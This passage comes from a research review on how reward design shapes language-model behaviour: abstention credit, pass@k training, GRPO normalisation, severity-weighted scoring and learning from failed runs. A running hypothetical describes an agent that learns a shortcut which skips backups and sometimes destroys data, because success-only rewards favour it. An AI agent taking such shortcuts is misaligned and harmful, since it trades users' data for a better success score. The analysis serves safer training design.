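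*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, reports that Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model, abstained more when its confidence was lower and when the instructions demanded more certainty. Relative to the stated threshold, the model gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have. Size may explain part of the difference from Moon's results, but the prompts also differed. All these tests were run on finished models, so none of them shows that right-or-wrong training caused the behaviour.

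### Training that gives credit for abstaining

Training experiments are more direct evidence. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained the same models by GRPO with two different rewards. The right-or-wrong reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They also tested a filter that kept runs ending in "I don't know" for any question the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The figures are averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered from memory:

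| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Filter that keeps some abstentions | 31.7% | 56.8% | 23.8% | 48.4% |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the models almost stopped abstaining and made more errors than before training, although their accuracy rose. The three-way reward removed most of the errors, but accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. Both versions learned from their failures, so the difference came from the change in the label. The filter reduced errors in one model and slightly increased them in the other.

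Such a filter could still follow the stated stakes exactly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty is equivalent to scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, where t is the required confidence. None of these scores is negative, so coin labels apply without rescaling. Developers keep every correct run, a fraction t of the abstentions and none of the wrong answers. If t is 0.75, the model that abstained on 60 per cent of its attempts at the hard question would abstain on 96 per cent after one round.

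The size of the credit for abstaining matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate credit can reduce wrong answers considerably without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an abstention the same reward as a correct answer. A model that never answered would earn full marks, but the trained Qwen3-8B still answered 45 per cent of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. If developers can't agree on how heavily to penalize errors, they can use the score from *BAS* (2026), which averages over many possible penalties and is highest, in expectation, for a model that reports its confidence truthfully.

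A reward can give a model an incentive to abstain without ensuring that the model knows its chance of being right, a caveat that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes about its own scoring rule. *KARL* (2026) argues that a fixed three-way reward falls short in GRPO training. One weakness follows from the arithmetic, because once a model abstains on every attempt at a question, all its attempts score the same and it learns nothing more from that question under GRPO.

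Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer only when its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, using examples at four thresholds. The model learned to answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64 per cent at 0.3 to 5 per cent at 0.75. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the model went back to answering 93 per cent.

### When variable results are useful

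Risky actions are sometimes the right ones. Take the earlier choice between a sure score of 0.6 and a 30 per cent chance of 1. If the agent can try eight times and keep its best result, the gamble yields

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

while eight safe attempts still yield 0.6. Programmers rely on this when they ask a model for several patches and use one that passes the tests.

The gamble keeps its advantage only if each attempt carries a small penalty, someone or something checks the results, and failures are reversible. An agent that stops at its first success needs about 3.1 attempts on average, so the gamble is better only if the penalty per attempt is less than about 0.16. Without a check, an agent that picked one of its eight results at random would again average 0.3.

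The database example shows how much reversibility matters. If the agent can retry until the update works, the careful method always succeeds eventually, and its average rises from 0.80 to 1. The shortcut also succeeds eventually, but it destroys data about 0.06 times per task along the way, so its average is −0.18. The shortcut's only advantage was that it failed less often, which matters little when the agent can retry after a harmless failure.

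### Training for success within several attempts

Developers can also train for success within k attempts, often written pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. On a single task, the same policy is best under either objective, because raising p always raises the chance of success within k attempts. The best policy can differ when a model can't tell its tasks apart.

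Suppose an agent has to find a file that is in folder A for 60 per cent of tasks and in folder B for the rest, and it can't tell which. It can open one folder per attempt and doesn't remember earlier attempts. The best policy for a single attempt always opens A and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A second attempt adds nothing, since it opens A again. The best policy for two attempts opens A 60 per cent of the time on each attempt and B otherwise. It succeeds within two attempts 76 per cent of the time, but on a single attempt it succeeds only 52 per cent of the time.

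Some success filters already train for repeated attempts, though their developers may not have intended it. As Davis and Recht showed in 2025, averaging the successful runs within each task first amounts to maximising log p, and

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)² / 2 + (1 − p)³ / 3 + …]

The kth power of (1 − p) is the chance that k attempts all fail. Raising log p therefore reduces the chance of failing once, twice in a row, three times in a row and so on, with less weight on the longer runs of failures. In the folder example, this filter settles at opening A 60 per cent of the time, while a filter that pools all the successes eventually opens A every time.

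*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains for the same sum, cut off at the number of attempts the model makes per task. This method still beat GRPO, so the loss in the folder example doesn't show that training for several attempts makes a model worse in general. The loss should be smaller when a model can tell which approach suits which task. The paper's tests used yes-or-no rewards, so they can't show what happens when a failed attempt does damage. Success within k attempts is the wrong aim for an agent that gets only one attempt at an irreversible action.

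### Scoring failures by severity

The most direct remedy for the database example is to score each failure by how much damage it does. There is little evidence for this approach. The experiments with three-way rewards come closest, but they distinguish only wrong answers from abstentions, and evidence is lacking from agents whose mistakes do different amounts of damage. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish errors of different magnitudes. They consider it impractical to match penalties to real-world harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user.

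Severe failures are also hard to observe. If an action destroys data in 5 per cent of attempts, developers need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. If it destroys data in one of every 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000. Deliberately testing on copies of real systems would be a safer way to find such failures than waiting for them to happen in use.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can remove part of the difference between large and small losses. In a group of 16, no run can score more than √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations below the average. A loss worth 2,000 successes therefore pushes the policy away only slightly harder than a loss worth 20. Leaving out the division preserves the difference but risks the instability described earlier.

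Developers who want to keep a simple filter can select runs by what the agent did as well as by how the run ended. In the database example, they could discard every run in which the agent skipped the backup, including the successful ones. This works after one round and doesn't require estimating how much harm a failure does. But developers have to know that skipping backups is dangerous, and a success filter discards the runs that would show this.

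### Measuring repeated success

An agent with an 80 per cent chance of completing any task has the same success rate as one that always completes 80 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest. If each agent attempts every task four times, the first succeeds on all four attempts for 41 per cent of tasks, and the second for 80 per cent. Users who need to rely on an agent would prefer the second, because they can learn which tasks to give it.

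Success rates for one attempt and within several attempts don't show how many tasks an agent completes on every attempt. If OpenWebRL's figures of 67 per cent for one attempt and over 90 per cent within four describe the same attempts, its agent could have completed anywhere from zero to about 59 per cent of tasks all four times. Developers have to measure this share separately, which requires no extra runs if they already run each task four times.

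Requiring repeated success detects unreliable agents, but it can't replace a score for how severe their failures are. The careful database method succeeds eight times in a row 17 per cent of the time, and the shortcut does so 27 per cent of the time, so this measure would make the shortcut look even better.

### Keeping failures as negative examples

Developers can also train an agent to move away from its failed runs. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on successful expert runs. They then let it attempt the same tasks, paired each of its worse runs with the expert's better one, and trained on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on the expert runs plus its own successes. The average rewards, out of 100, were:

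| Test | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 54.3 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 66.4 | 72.4 |

The gains were largest on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that the model learned something more general from the failures than which runs to copy. The experiment is old and the model small, but the comparisons with GRPO in the previous section point to the same conclusion.

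Pairwise comparisons, like other rankings, don't record how much worse one failure is than another. Suppose developers score a destroyed database at −20 and pair careful runs with shortcut runs at random. The shortcut run scores higher in 17 per cent of pairs, the careful run scores higher in 13 per cent, and the rest are ties. An agent trained on these pairs would still learn to prefer the shortcut, even though the training set contains every disaster with its correct score. Weighting each pair by the difference between its two scores, as in Schlag's rule, reverses the result, and the careful method leads by 1.12 to 0.17.
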